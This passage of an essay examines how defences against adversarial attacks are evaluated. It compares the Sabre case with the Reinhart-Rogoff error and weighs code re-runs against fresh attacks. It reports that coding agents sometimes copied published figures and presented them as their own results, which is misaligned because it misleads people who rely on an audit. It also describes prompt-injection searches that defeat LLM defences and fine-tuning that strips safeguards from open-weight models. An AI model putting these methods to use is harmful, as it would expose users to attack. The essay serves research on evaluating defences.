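With the wrapper in place, the program ignores the averaging and calculates the slopes as 3 and −1. It brightens the first pixel and darkens the second by the same amount. The average doesn't change, so the classifier receives the same picture as before, and repeating the step achieves nothing. Sabre's filter is much more complicated than an average of two pixels, but the wrapper gave the attack wrong slopes in the same general way.

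Carlini fixed the evaluation by deleting the wrapper's name, BPDAWrapper, from one line. This lowered robust accuracy on MNIST to below 5%, and it fell to 0% when he ran the attack for 100 steps. The well-known 0% result therefore also depended on a longer attack, though the corrected line accounted for nearly all of the drop.

Using the wrapper was defensible. The paper that introduced BPDA notes that it can sometimes give a more useful gradient even where a true one exists. The mistake was to run the attack only with the wrapper, when trying it without would have taken a few minutes.

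Carlini's paper gives no evidence of what the first release produced when he ran it unchanged. It may have reproduced the published accuracies, as the Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet reproduced −0.1%. The authors later said that this release was incomplete, which makes its output harder to guess.

### A rounding step with its slope reversed

Diallo and Patras answered with a new version of the code. It added a step that rounds off pixel values before the defence classifies the image, which the published paper had not described.

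Rounding pixel values is a surprisingly good defence on MNIST. In the code that Carlini published, the number of decimal places depends on a setting called eps, which is evidently the size of the change the defence is meant to withstand. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, the formula gives no decimal places, so every pixel becomes 0 or 1. Most pixels in these images are already nearly black or nearly white. If an attacker brightens a black pixel to 0.3, it rounds back to 0, and a white pixel darkened to 0.7 rounds back to 1. The attacker can only flip the intermediate greys, which lie mostly along the edges of the strokes.

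Rounding protects photographs much less. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, is 0.031, and at that limit the same formula rounds to one decimal place. The boundaries between rounded values then lie at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. If brightness values are evenly spread, the attacker can push about 62% of them across a boundary. This may be why the authors told Carlini, when he sent them his second attack, that the rounding needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10.

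The fault lay in how the code handled the gradient of this rounding step. A rounding function is a staircase, flat except where it jumps, so its true slope is zero almost everywhere. The authors had written an approximation that was supposed to supply a usable slope. But the slope of their function works out at minus a constant, which the code calls the error coefficient. The attacker therefore received

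gradient = −(error coefficient) × (slope of the loss at the rounded pixel)

The size of the constant hardly matters, because the standard attack uses only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by a fixed amount. But the minus sign reversed the attack. The program darkened pixels it should have brightened, and vice versa, so each step tended to make the image easier to classify.

After breaking one version of the defence by removing a wrapper, Carlini broke the next by putting the BPDA wrapper around the rounding function, where it belonged. A rounded pixel stays fairly close to the original, so pretending that rounding does nothing gives roughly the right gradient direction.

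The corrected attack succeeded on 21% of MNIST images. Sabre, with all its filtering, still held on most images, but it did worse than rounding alone, against which the reported success rate is 13%. The two figures may come from attacks of different strength, so the gap doesn't prove that the filtering did harm. But it gives no evidence that the filtering, which was the invention the paper set out to test, helped.

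### A flat gradient and a backward step

Carlini then emailed the authors six times over six weeks to ask what further change they had in mind, and he also contacted the conference's programme chairs. He published his account on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, without having seen the new code, which arrived in late May. He put the patch at about 300 lines and noted that the paper described none of the changes.

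In this third version, the rounding step returned a gradient of zero. The standard attack moves each pixel by α times the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image does not change. Such an evaluation measures little more than accuracy on ordinary images. When Carlini commented out one line during the attack, robust accuracy fell from 90% to 0%.

The fourth version gave the attacker a usable gradient and then moved the wrong way along it. The rule for a correct step, given earlier, adds α times the sign of the gradient in order to raise the loss. Here the code in effect did this:

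next x = Proj(x − α · sign(gradient of the loss at x))

The program was searching for the version of each image that was easiest for the classifier. After Carlini reversed the direction of the search, robust accuracy was 4%.

When Carlini ran the fourth version unchanged, it gave 100% robust accuracy, while the paper had reported 93%. Even an auditor who knew nothing about gradients would have noticed the mismatch, which suggests that the published figure came from different code. A perfect score under attack is also suspicious in itself. Still, the re-run could not have shown how strong the defence was. It gave a figure seven points higher than the published one, while the true figure was at least 89 points lower.

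### What the authors replied

Diallo and Patras said the first release of the code was incomplete. They said the missing component was not fundamental to their method and that a conference paper had no room for it. Carlini thought these positions contradicted each other. If the method didn't need the component, his first attack had already shown the defence to be insecure. If the method did need it, the paper should have described it.

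The argument about space has some merit. Carlini and colleagues had themselves written in 2019 that it can be difficult to specify every detail of a defence in a conference paper, so they treated the source code as the definitive reference. But Sabre takes up 19 pages of the proceedings, and the first release of the code also left out the component. For a time, outsiders had no description of the defence that the authors stood by.

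The authors' replies also concerned the threat model (what an attacker may know and do), the use of adaptive attacks and the training settings. All three can be good grounds for rejecting an attack. Under the 2019 checklist, a critic must stay within the defence's stated threat model. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, a larger change doesn't disprove it. A model trained with different settings is a different model and may be weaker, which is why the checklist includes releasing the trained model that was tested.

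However, these objections do little to undermine Carlini's first attack. He took the authors' own attack code and restored the correct gradient. This doesn't enlarge the change the attacker may make. The attack does assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but the checklist treats this as the normal assumption in security, because designers can't count on keeping a method secret.

None of the objections justifies the accuracy claimed at a limit of 0.5. An attacker can replace a digit with a grey square without knowing anything about the model, and no training method can teach a classifier which digit the square replaced. Carlini wrote that this ceiling on accuracy holds for any model, defence or training method.

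### Errors that favour the attacker

The mistakes in Sabre's code all made the defence look stronger, but an error in attack code can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Stanislav Fort documented such a case in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). He and a colleague had proposed a defence that combines a classifier's readings of the same image at several resolutions. In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Carlini and two others reported that they had cut its accuracy under attack to nearly zero.

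The attack was allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255, and it ran for up to 20 rounds. The code enforced this limit within each round, but it measured the change from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. A pixel could therefore change by up to n × 8/255 after n rounds, or 160/255 after 20. Fort measured a total change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three.

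From the sixteenth round on, the attack could change a pixel by more than half the brightness scale, which is enough to turn any picture into a grey square. Accuracy near zero would then be expected of any defence, good or bad.

Fort had first tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the change, and got inconsistent results. He then read the attackers' private repository and found the fault. Zhang agreed with him by email on 10 December 2024, and the senior author, Florian Tramèr, apologised publicly two days later.

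With the limit enforced, Fort measured accuracy of more than 20% on a set of colour photographs with 100 categories. The figure is preliminary and comes from the defence's own designer. Fort also tested a considerably stronger version than Zhang and colleagues had attacked, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the bug was real, and some of the most experienced attackers in the field missed it. Auditors who break a defence with a new attack have to let others inspect their own code too.

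A small detail can also change the result when the attack stays the same. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a safety layer around a chatbot. With the same attack, prompts, defence and grader, the defence showed a significant benefit in either three of four test conditions or none, depending only on the text in one internal slot. The fault was in what the defence could read while researchers were scoring it. A stronger attack would not have revealed this, but reading the evaluation code might have.

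### The spreadsheet and the attack code

In both the Sabre case and the Reinhart-Rogoff correction, someone found the faults by reading the original working and changing it to see what happened, so both are reanalyses. An attentive reader could also have challenged a printed result in each paper. The 2010 economics paper had a column of country growth rates that did not match the average underneath, and *Sabre* had a graph with a point that no classifier could reach.

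The later corrections also combined fixes with other revisions, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the original claims still hold. Reinhart and Rogoff's errata extended the formula and replaced New Zealand's growth series in the same document. Diallo and Patras repaired their code and added new parts to the defence.

The cases differ most in where the faults lay. The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet error left rows out of an average. Such an error can move the average only as far as the omitted rows differ from the rest, and on its own this one moved the correct figure by just 0.3 percentage points.

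Sabre's faults came earlier in the calculation than Reinhart and Rogoff's, in the attack that produces the observations. When an attack doesn't work, nearly every test case that should count against the defence counts in its favour. Changing the weights or exclusions at the averaging stage could not have corrected this, because the defence's failures were missing from the data. Correcting only the spreadsheet formula would have left Reinhart and Rogoff with average growth of 0.3% at high debt, which they could still have called a collapse, but correcting one line of Sabre's first release reduced Sabre's accuracy on MNIST to less than 5%.

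## The case for re-running published code

Carlini could repair Sabre's evaluation because Diallo and Patras had released their code, and Herndon could explain the −0.1% once he had the spreadsheet. People who favour re-running published code think that anyone who claims a defence works should provide code that an outsider can run, and that somebody should run it before others rely on the claim. Economists have worked this way for some years, so there is decent evidence about what the practice requires and which errors it catches.

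### What a re-run gives an auditor

A re-run takes little specialist skill. The auditor installs the software, runs it and compares the output with the paper. A new attack needs expertise that few people have, and if it fails, outsiders can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attacker weak. Experts also make mistakes. The attackers who tested Fort's defence, for example, let the permitted change grow from round to round. A re-run is informative even when it fails, because it tests whether the published number can be reproduced, within some random variation between runs.

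Authors also find the results hard to dispute. The Institute for Replication, a research network led by the economist Abel Brodeur, sends its reports to the original authors before releasing them. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) describes 110 of these checks. After exchanging comments, the replicators and the original authors still disagreed about 23% of the articles. Most of these disputes were about whether an alternative analysis was valid, according to the paper's supplement. None were about whether a coding error existed, although the two sides sometimes disagreed about how much an error mattered.

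A re-run also gives reanalysis a baseline. Suppose an auditor changes one line of code and gets a different figure from the one in the paper. The gap has two parts:

published − altered = (published − re-run) + (re-run − altered)

The first bracket is the discrepancy that existed before the auditor changed anything, and the second is the effect of the change. For Sabre's fourth release the three figures were 93%, 100% and 4%, so the 89-point gap is the sum of −7 and 96. For the −0.1% in the Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet, the first bracket was zero, so the critics could attribute the whole gap to the lines they had changed. Herndon had no reproduced figure to use as a baseline while he was working from the public data.

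Finally, researchers who know that others will run their code have a reason to check, before they release it, that it runs and produces the numbers in the paper.

### What economists learned by checking code

The practice goes back to the 1980s. In a two-year project at the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, Dewald, Thursby and Anderson collected programs and data from authors and tried to reproduce their published results. They concluded in *Replication in Empirical Economics* (1986) that inadvertent errors in empirical articles were commonplace.

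Reproduction rates were still low three decades later. Chang and Li (2018) excluded papers that relied entirely on confidential data or needed software versions they did not own, and tried to reproduce the other 59. They succeeded with 29 (49%), and needed the authors' help to do so. Their success rate was about three times higher for journals that required data and code as a condition of publication.

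Such a requirement does little if nobody enforces it. Brodeur looked up 75 articles from 2022 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, which had a mandatory data-sharing policy. He found no replication package (the data and code that let others repeat an analysis) for 47 of them. He wrote to the authors who had not supplied one, and seven then did.

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes several of the discipline's leading journals, made enforcement routine. It appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first data editor in 2018. Under the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the data editor checks that results can be reproduced and verifies what authors say about their data. The data editor's running totals since 2019 are about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports, or 1.6 reports per manuscript. Each report tells the authors what to improve before publication. Vilhuber's group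 now handles about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after some 20 hours of training, which is good evidence that a re-run takes little skill.

However, data editors only check that a package is complete and that running its code produces output similar to what the article reports. As Brodeur and colleagues point out, they don't look for coding errors or try alternative analyses.

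The Institute for Replication re-examined 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, published in 12 leading journals in 2022 and 2023. Its teams re-ran the authors' code, read it for mistakes and tested whether the results held under other reasonable choices. Most teams formed at replication games, one-day events where small groups of researchers each check an article in their own subfield. Teams worked on an article for 13 days on average.

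The teams reproduced over 85% of the results but found coding errors in 26 of the 110 articles (24%), not counting trivial faults such as a missing software package. Ten articles had mistakes in their control variables and eight in their choice of observations, the same type of mistake as the Reinhart-Rogoff formula error. The worst cases included data with a very large number of duplicated observations and a study that mislabelled the treatment whose effect it set out to measure, for many or all of its observations.

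Not all of these errors changed an article's conclusions, though Brodeur and colleagues call several major. *A New Hope*, the researchers' account of the project, mentions only occasional corrections to published work. The reanalyses exclude the coding errors but give a rough idea of how fragile the conclusions were in general. Of 2,695 reanalyses of statistically significant estimates, 72% gave a significant result in the same direction. The share was 64% when the teams changed which observations to include, and 74% when they changed the weights. Only three articles lost all their significant results.

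About a quarter of articles in excellent journals contained a coding error, but whole results seem to have collapsed much less often. The Reinhart-Rogoff case, in which several faults combined to produce the headline number, is not typical of what code-checkers find. The sample is also favourable, because these journals demand data and code, and data editors had already re-run the code for most of the articles. Brodeur and colleagues think 85% may be an optimistic upper bound for the two disciplines.

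Results from the same project qualify the claim about skill. More experienced teams tended to find less robust results, probably because they knew better where to look. About 8% of the teams worked for more than 100 days, typically because they had found a major error and exchanged several rounds of correspondence with the authors. Running code takes little effort, but reading it well and defending the findings can take months.

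Evidence from political science suggests that missing materials are a bigger obstacle than faulty ones. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu (2026) used an AI-assisted workflow to re-run studies from three of the field's top journals. In a sample of 384 studies published between 2010 and 2025, the share that reproduced in full rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted a common transparency policy to 79.8% afterwards. Of the 251 studies with an accessible replication package, 237 (94.4%) reproduced and only 14 failed. The other 133 evidently had no package that an outsider could use.

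### Artifact evaluation in security research

Security research started with lower reproducibility. In 2023 Olszewski and colleagues published a check of nearly 750 machine-learning papers that had appeared at four leading security conferences, including IEEE S&P, between 2013 and 2022. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), only 40% of the papers came with artifacts (released code and data), and 44% of the available artifacts ran. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that 46% ran and that only 20% of the tested repositories produced the published results. If that 20% holds for all the released code, outsiders could reproduce about 8% of the papers.

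The gap between 8% and the 85% in economics exaggerates the difference between the fields. Olszewski's team included papers without code in its total and went back to 2013, when sharing was less common, while Brodeur's teams picked recent articles from journals that require sharing. But even among papers with code, 20% is very low for a field whose researchers write code as part of their job.

Many computer science conferences now offer artifact evaluation, in which volunteers test the code behind a paper and award badges to those that pass. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* credits the process with encouraging authors to share code and catching programs that don't run. It also describes three weaknesses. Authors can decline to take part. At most venues the volunteers start after the conference has accepted the paper, so a failure doesn't affect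 the decision. And the badges for functional and reusable code certify that a program can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could earn these badges with working code while reporting figures from a more favourable run.

Panellists cited in the same paper agreed that evaluators should focus on making artifacts available and reusable, not on checking exact numbers. That makes sense if the aim is to help other researchers build on the work, but someone deciding whether to rely on a defence needs the numbers checked. The AEA's process suits that purpose better, because its data editor runs the code before the paper is published.

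Code has at least become easier to find. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected 1,892 artifacts from papers at the same four conferences in 2023–2025, and 1,388 of them contained source code.

Published code may not run. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI systems that check software for security holes. Outsiders could access an artifact for 59 of them. Chen ran the code of 18 papers exactly as released, and 10 completed the workflow described in the paper. Fixing only the software environment, such as by installing the right version of a library, raised the count to 11. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that a paper can easily come with code and still leave an auditor with no results to compare with the published ones.

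Chen also distinguishes between code that produces a signal and code whose signal means what its authors think it means. In 30 cases where a program appeared to exploit a security hole, the audit also ran the program against a patched copy of the software. A genuine exploit should fail once the hole is closed, so if the program still reports success, its reports are not evidence of an exploit. Auditors of defences can use a similar check by running the attack on the same model with the defence switched off. If the attack still fails, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works. This check would not have exposed the bug in Sabre, which was in the defence's own code, but it takes minutes and would catch many cruder faults.

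### Have AI agents changed the cost?

Checking published code by hand is slow. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years on it, a little over a working week for each of the roughly 300 papers with code. Brodeur and Barbarioli argue in *The Replication Engine* that manual checking can't keep up with the three million papers published each year, and that AI could do much of it.

The best-designed test of that idea gave discouraging results. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) held seven AI replication games between February and November 2024, which they report in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results from a published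 article, look for coding errors and propose further checks.

The teams without AI reproduced the results in 94% of cases, the AI-assisted teams in 91%, and the AI-led teams in 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer errors of every kind. The teams without AI found significantly more major errors than the AI-assisted teams. The organisers suggest that over-reliance on AI is a known hazard of such work, and it may explain the difference.

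The 37% is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 people had to pass files and error messages to a chat assistant, whereas today's coding agents install software, run programs and fix errors without help. Three benchmarks track this change. CORE-Bench uses papers from computer science, social science and medicine. In its hardest tier, an agent must get a paper's code running and answer questions about the output. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents used a four-point scale to rate how well social science papers reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers.

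| Date | Test | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CORE-Bench, hardest tier | CORE-Agent with GPT-4o | 19% |
| July 2025 | REPRO-Bench | CORE-Agent | 21.4% |
| October 2025 | CORE-Bench, hardest tier | CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% |
| December 2025 | CORE-Bench, hardest tier, regraded | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% |
| June 2026 | SocSci-Repro-Bench | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.4% |

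The REPRO-Bench figure covers three existing agents, the best of which scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The benchmark's designers later reached 36.6% with an agent they built for the task.

The jump at the end of 2025 came in large part from the software around the model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% inside the benchmark developers' own agent program and 78% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The rest of the rise came from correcting the benchmark. Carlini reported several grading errors, including correct answers marked down for tiny rounding differences and questions that were ambiguous. After the developers corrected the grades and dropped one impossible task, the score rose to 95%. These faults in the evaluation code surfaced when an outsider re-ran the benchmark with a better agent.

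In the first half of 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues found that the AI agent Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, compared with 62.1% for OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. Much of the difference came from obstacles such as missing software and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code got past all of them, while Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Nearly all the tasks came from results that the researchers had already reproduced by hand, so the scores measure how well agents run sound code. Newer models have come out since.

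High scores may also partly reflect answers that the agents recalled or inferred instead of computing. On the social science papers in CORE-Bench, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors' names, but their scores fell to 88.9% and 76.5% when Alizadeh and colleagues removed this information.

Running agents on 45 CORE-Bench papers cost $107 with GPT-4.1 and $32 with GPT-5, or about $2.40 and 70 cents a paper, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues estimate that human checks cost hundreds of dollars per study. At $2.40 each, an agent could attempt all 1,388 of the recent security artifacts with source code for about $3,300.

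That sum is only a rough guide, because the two agents behind those prices solved a third of the papers or fewer, and better agents may cost more. CORE-Bench also included only papers whose code ran in less than 45 minutes. An evaluation that attacks a large model thousands of times can need far more computing, and using an agent doesn't eliminate that cost. But agents have largely removed the labour of getting somebody else's code to run, which used to be the main deterrent.

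### Agents that look for errors

Executing code is the easier part of an audit. An auditor also wants to know how many real faults an agent finds and how often it reports faults that don't exist, but there is much less evidence on both.

In an early example, Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist for evaluating defences and a screenshot from the Sabre paper, and asked it to name one concerning thing about a particular figure or paragraph. GPT-4 correctly identified both of the paper's impossible results, and used the checklist's grey-image argument for one of them.

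Diallo and Patras replied that nobody should use generative models to judge research papers, because such models make factual mistakes and lean towards whatever their input suggests. This is no defence of the two results, since Carlini had checked GPT-4's answers himself. It is stronger as a warning about wider use. Carlini had told the model where to look, and asking for "one thing that is concerning" prompts it to complain about a sound paper as much as a flawed one. Someone would have to ask the model the same question about many papers with correct results to measure the rate of false alarms.

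REPRO-Bench came closer to testing judgement, because the agents had to decide whether a paper reproduced. All three agents did significantly better on papers with the top reproducibility score than on the rest. This is worrying for an audit, which mainly needs to find the papers with problems.

The AEA has nevertheless begun to use such tools. In August, Rousseau (2026) told members in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements* that AEA journals would run Refine, an AI-assisted verification tool, on papers that editors have invited authors to revise or are seriously considering for revision. The journals will use it only to catch technical mistakes, and authors in a pilot were overwhelmingly in favour. Authors receive the comments and only have to act on those they find useful. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms when the author wants the paper to be right, but it would work less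 well in an audit of a company's defence, where the author may prefer to dismiss an inconvenient comment.

### False assurance, tidied code and shared blind spots

Critics of re-running worry most about what happens when the number matches. The Institute for Replication's figures can be used to estimate how often code that reproduces a result still contains errors. If over 85% of its 110 articles reproduced, at most 16 did not. The teams found coding errors in 26 articles, so at least 10 articles with errors reproduced, even if all the articles that failed also had errors. Between about 11% and 28% of the articles that reproduced therefore had a known coding error, and Brodeur and colleagues think their teams missed others.

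Some faults don't show up in code, and re-running the code just repeats them. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* draws on a review by Arp and colleagues of 30 papers from top security conferences. They found that 90% had sampling bias, meaning that the data did not represent the cases the paper was about, and that 60% assumed an unsuitable threat model.

Supporters of re-running say that it is a first step and that nobody should read a pass as proof that a defence works. They are right, but a badge next to a paper's title encourages that reading. The danger is greater for defences than for economics, because a coding error in an economics paper can push the result in either direction, whereas the most common faults in a defence evaluation make the defence look stronger than it is. A pass does rule out plain misreporting, such as the small transcription mistakes that Brodeur's teams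 found in 13 articles. Otherwise, auditors gain most when a re-run fails, or when it succeeds and they go on to read and alter the code.

Authors may also release code that differs from the code that produced the paper. Usually they mean no harm. They delete abandoned code, merge scripts and rename files, and change a line in the process. It can then be impossible to work out what was originally run. Sabre's authors at first insisted that rounding was a necessary part of the defence, and later said that a version without it accurately reflected the original experiments. Carlini observed that these claims could not both be true.

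Checks before publication can also erase the record of errors. When a data editor reports a mismatch, the authors revise the package or the article until the two agree, so later readers get better code but cannot see what was wrong. The Reinhart-Rogoff spreadsheet was revealing because it was the working file and still contained the formula whose range was too short. If Reinhart and Rogoff had prepared a clean version for the public, they might well have fixed the formula, and nobody else would have seen where the −0.1% came from.

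The remedy is to preserve the code as it was when the authors computed their results, with a date they can't alter, and to publish the tidy version beside it. An auditor could then compare the two versions, and a repaired mistake would appear among the differences. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* makes a similar demand, where "nonrepudiable" means that authors cannot later disown a result.

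The last objection is that researchers increasingly let AI write their code, and a checker that runs on the same model as the author's coding assistant may overlook the mistakes that the assistant tends to make. If two reviewers each miss 40% of serious bugs, together they miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4) when their oversights are unrelated, but still 40% when their oversights coincide. Two copies of one model are probably somewhere in between, but direct measurements seem to be lacking.

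Alizadeh and colleagues did find a related weakness in ten tasks whose results could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the replication package. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code recognised it in only 63.3% of attempts and Codex in 90.0%. In the other attempts, the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper and report it as their own result. The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose results close to the published ones, and accuracy on these tasks was 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. The percentages are rough because there were only ten tasks, but the failure matters because using an auditor that confirms results without computing them is worse than having no auditor.

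An easy way to fix this fault is to withhold the published results from the agent until it has reported its own figure. Access to the paper raised Claude Code's overall score by only about one point, from 93.4% to 94.5%, so withholding the results loses little. Codex gained more from the paper, and a weaker agent might need the description of the method with the results blacked out.

Shared blind spots call for more independence than that, such as a different company's model or a fresh implementation. In 23 exercises, Brodeur's teams rewrote an analysis in other software or without looking at the original code. Three of these exercises produced major differences and ten produced minor ones. Agents can now attempt such rewrites too, as the title of *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) suggests. A second program written from the paper's description won't carry over a typing error from the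 first, but it may well repeat a misunderstanding that both models share.

At every event in the AI replication games, two of the articles contained coding errors that the organisers knew about but had not made public, which let them measure what checkers missed. People who audit defences could build a similar test by planting faults in sound evaluation code, such as by reversing the sign of a gradient or dropping a block of test cases. Including some unaltered programs would also let them measure the rate of false alarms.

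## The case for attacking the defence afresh

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested a defence called thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros before it reaches the classifier. The paper that proposed the defence claimed 80% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The three researchers also got 80% with the original attack, but their own attack cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives around 50%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

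The published number was reproducible but was a very poor guide to the strength of the defence. Researchers who specialise in adaptive attacks think such cases are typical.

### One successful attack is enough

Someone who calls a system secure is making a claim about every attack an adversary might try. Write A for the set of attacks within the stated limits, and S(a) for the success rate of attack a. The claim is then

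S(a) ≤ s, for every a in A

An evaluation measures S for one attack or a handful, and a faithful re-run measures it again for the same attacks. Repeating the re-run does not test any other attack in A, and one new attack with a success rate above s is enough to refute the claim.

Tramèr and colleagues add that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, which they call an informal "no-free-lunch theorem". Surviving a known attack is therefore poor evidence that a defence is strong, particularly if its designers had that attack in mind.

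A result from Nasr and colleagues shows that passing a fixed test can mean little. They studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The popular benchmark AgentDojo includes a ready-made set of these attacks. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the ready-made attacks succeeded 0% of the time, but an automated search for better wording succeeded in 75% of cases. Someone could therefore have put a useless filter in front of GPT-5 Mini, run the standard test and reported perfect protection, and re-running their code would have reproduced that result.

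A designer can also support a universal claim with a mathematical proof. Two of the defences at the conference that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner surveyed had such proofs, and the survey excluded both. The dispute concerns the much larger number of defences supported only by failed attacks.

### What happened to 34 defences

Three surveys make up most of the record.

| Survey | Defences tested | Claims that failed |
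|---|---|---|
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) | 9 | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | 13 | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues (2025) | 12 | 12 |

The 2018 survey covered nine defences from papers accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue. All were supposed to hold against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven depended on gradient masking. Six of those failed completely, and the attack on the seventh succeeded 45% of the time. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". The three researchers carried out an attack of that kind, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The two surviving defences were both forms of adversarial training.

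By 2020 designers had acted on the criticism, and nearly all of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues chose included an adaptive attack. All thirteen defences still did substantially worse than claimed, though accuracy did not always fall to zero. One classifier's accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

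Nasr and colleagues tested defences for language models with automated attacks that repeat the same loop: propose a prompt, score the system's response, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. In one version, a language model reads the method section of the defence's paper and learns from its own failed attempts. Two defences that rearrange or mark the text of a prompt had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, but the automated attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, still failed 71% of the time.

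In total, 32 of 34 claims failed, but this is not a failure rate for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues picked papers that illustrated different ideas. Nasr and colleagues' "12 out of 12" result does not cover every approach either. They skipped a family of defences in which the agent settles on its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They say such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

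A defence can still be useful even if the claim made for it is broken. Spotlighting, one of the two prompt-based defences, cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, though it made almost no difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

### Bugs or badly chosen attacks?

If most of these evaluations failed because of coding errors, someone reading the code could have caught the errors. Tramèr and colleagues describe their reasoning for each defence in enough detail to try to count how many failed this way.

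| Problem with the original test | Defences |
|---|---|
| The attack was too weak or did not suit the defence | 9 |
| A numerical fault in the code blocked the attack | 1 |
| The attack code was non-standard, which the designers say they intended | 1 |
| The cause is unclear | 2 |

The clear coding fault was in a defence based on error-correcting codes, which combines many small classifiers. Its code in effect computed log(exp(y)), which equals y mathematically but made the gradients unstable when computed with a limited number of digits. Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant steps and changed the loss, and accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. A few standard refinements took it below 5%. The paper had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey, which was the same warning sign as in Sabre.

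In the disputed case, the attack moved each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign. When a classifier is confident, the gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller, so the attack barely changes the pixels. The designers said they had meant to leave out the sign.

One of the two unclear cases is a defence for speech recognition. The original attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could distort the recording, which convinced Tramèr and colleagues that something was wrong. They wrote their own version from the paper's description and it succeeded every time. This points to a bug in the designers' attack code, which they had not released, so nobody could check. The other case is EMPIR, a group of classifiers that store numbers at different levels of precision. A simple attack broke it, and the survey doesn't explain why the original one had not.

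Coding faults therefore account for between one and four of the thirteen failures. The other two surveys don't allow a proper count. The 2018 paper attributes all seven failures to gradient masking and mentions no decisive bug, but four of the seven defences had no complete public code to check. Nasr and colleagues blame fixed prompts and weak searches and also report no bugs. An attacker whose new method works has little reason to find out why the old one didn't, so some bugs have probably gone unrecorded. Even so, most of these tests seem to have failed because the designers chose the wrong attack, which their code may have run correctly.

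### Small changes to the designers' own test

Some weak attacks need only a change of settings. One of the thirteen defences trains several classifiers together and rewards them for differing in how they rank the wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' own evaluation code and trained model, and strengthened the attack one step at a time:

| Change, added to those above | Accuracy under attack |
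|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several more attempts with that attack | 0% |

The first three changes only alter the size and number of steps, and they account for almost four-fifths of the fall. An auditor could have made them in an afternoon without any new idea about how to attack the defence.

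Safeguards for open-weight models raise a similar problem. Anyone can download such a model, so an attacker can try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) proposed a method to prevent this and called it the first to withstand the rigorous attacks that its designers had considered. The paper thanked Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and Carlini, among others, for discussions.

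A few months later, Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024) re-examined this safeguard and an earlier one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the original tests, such as shuffling the training examples differently or adjusting the training settings, could undo the protection.

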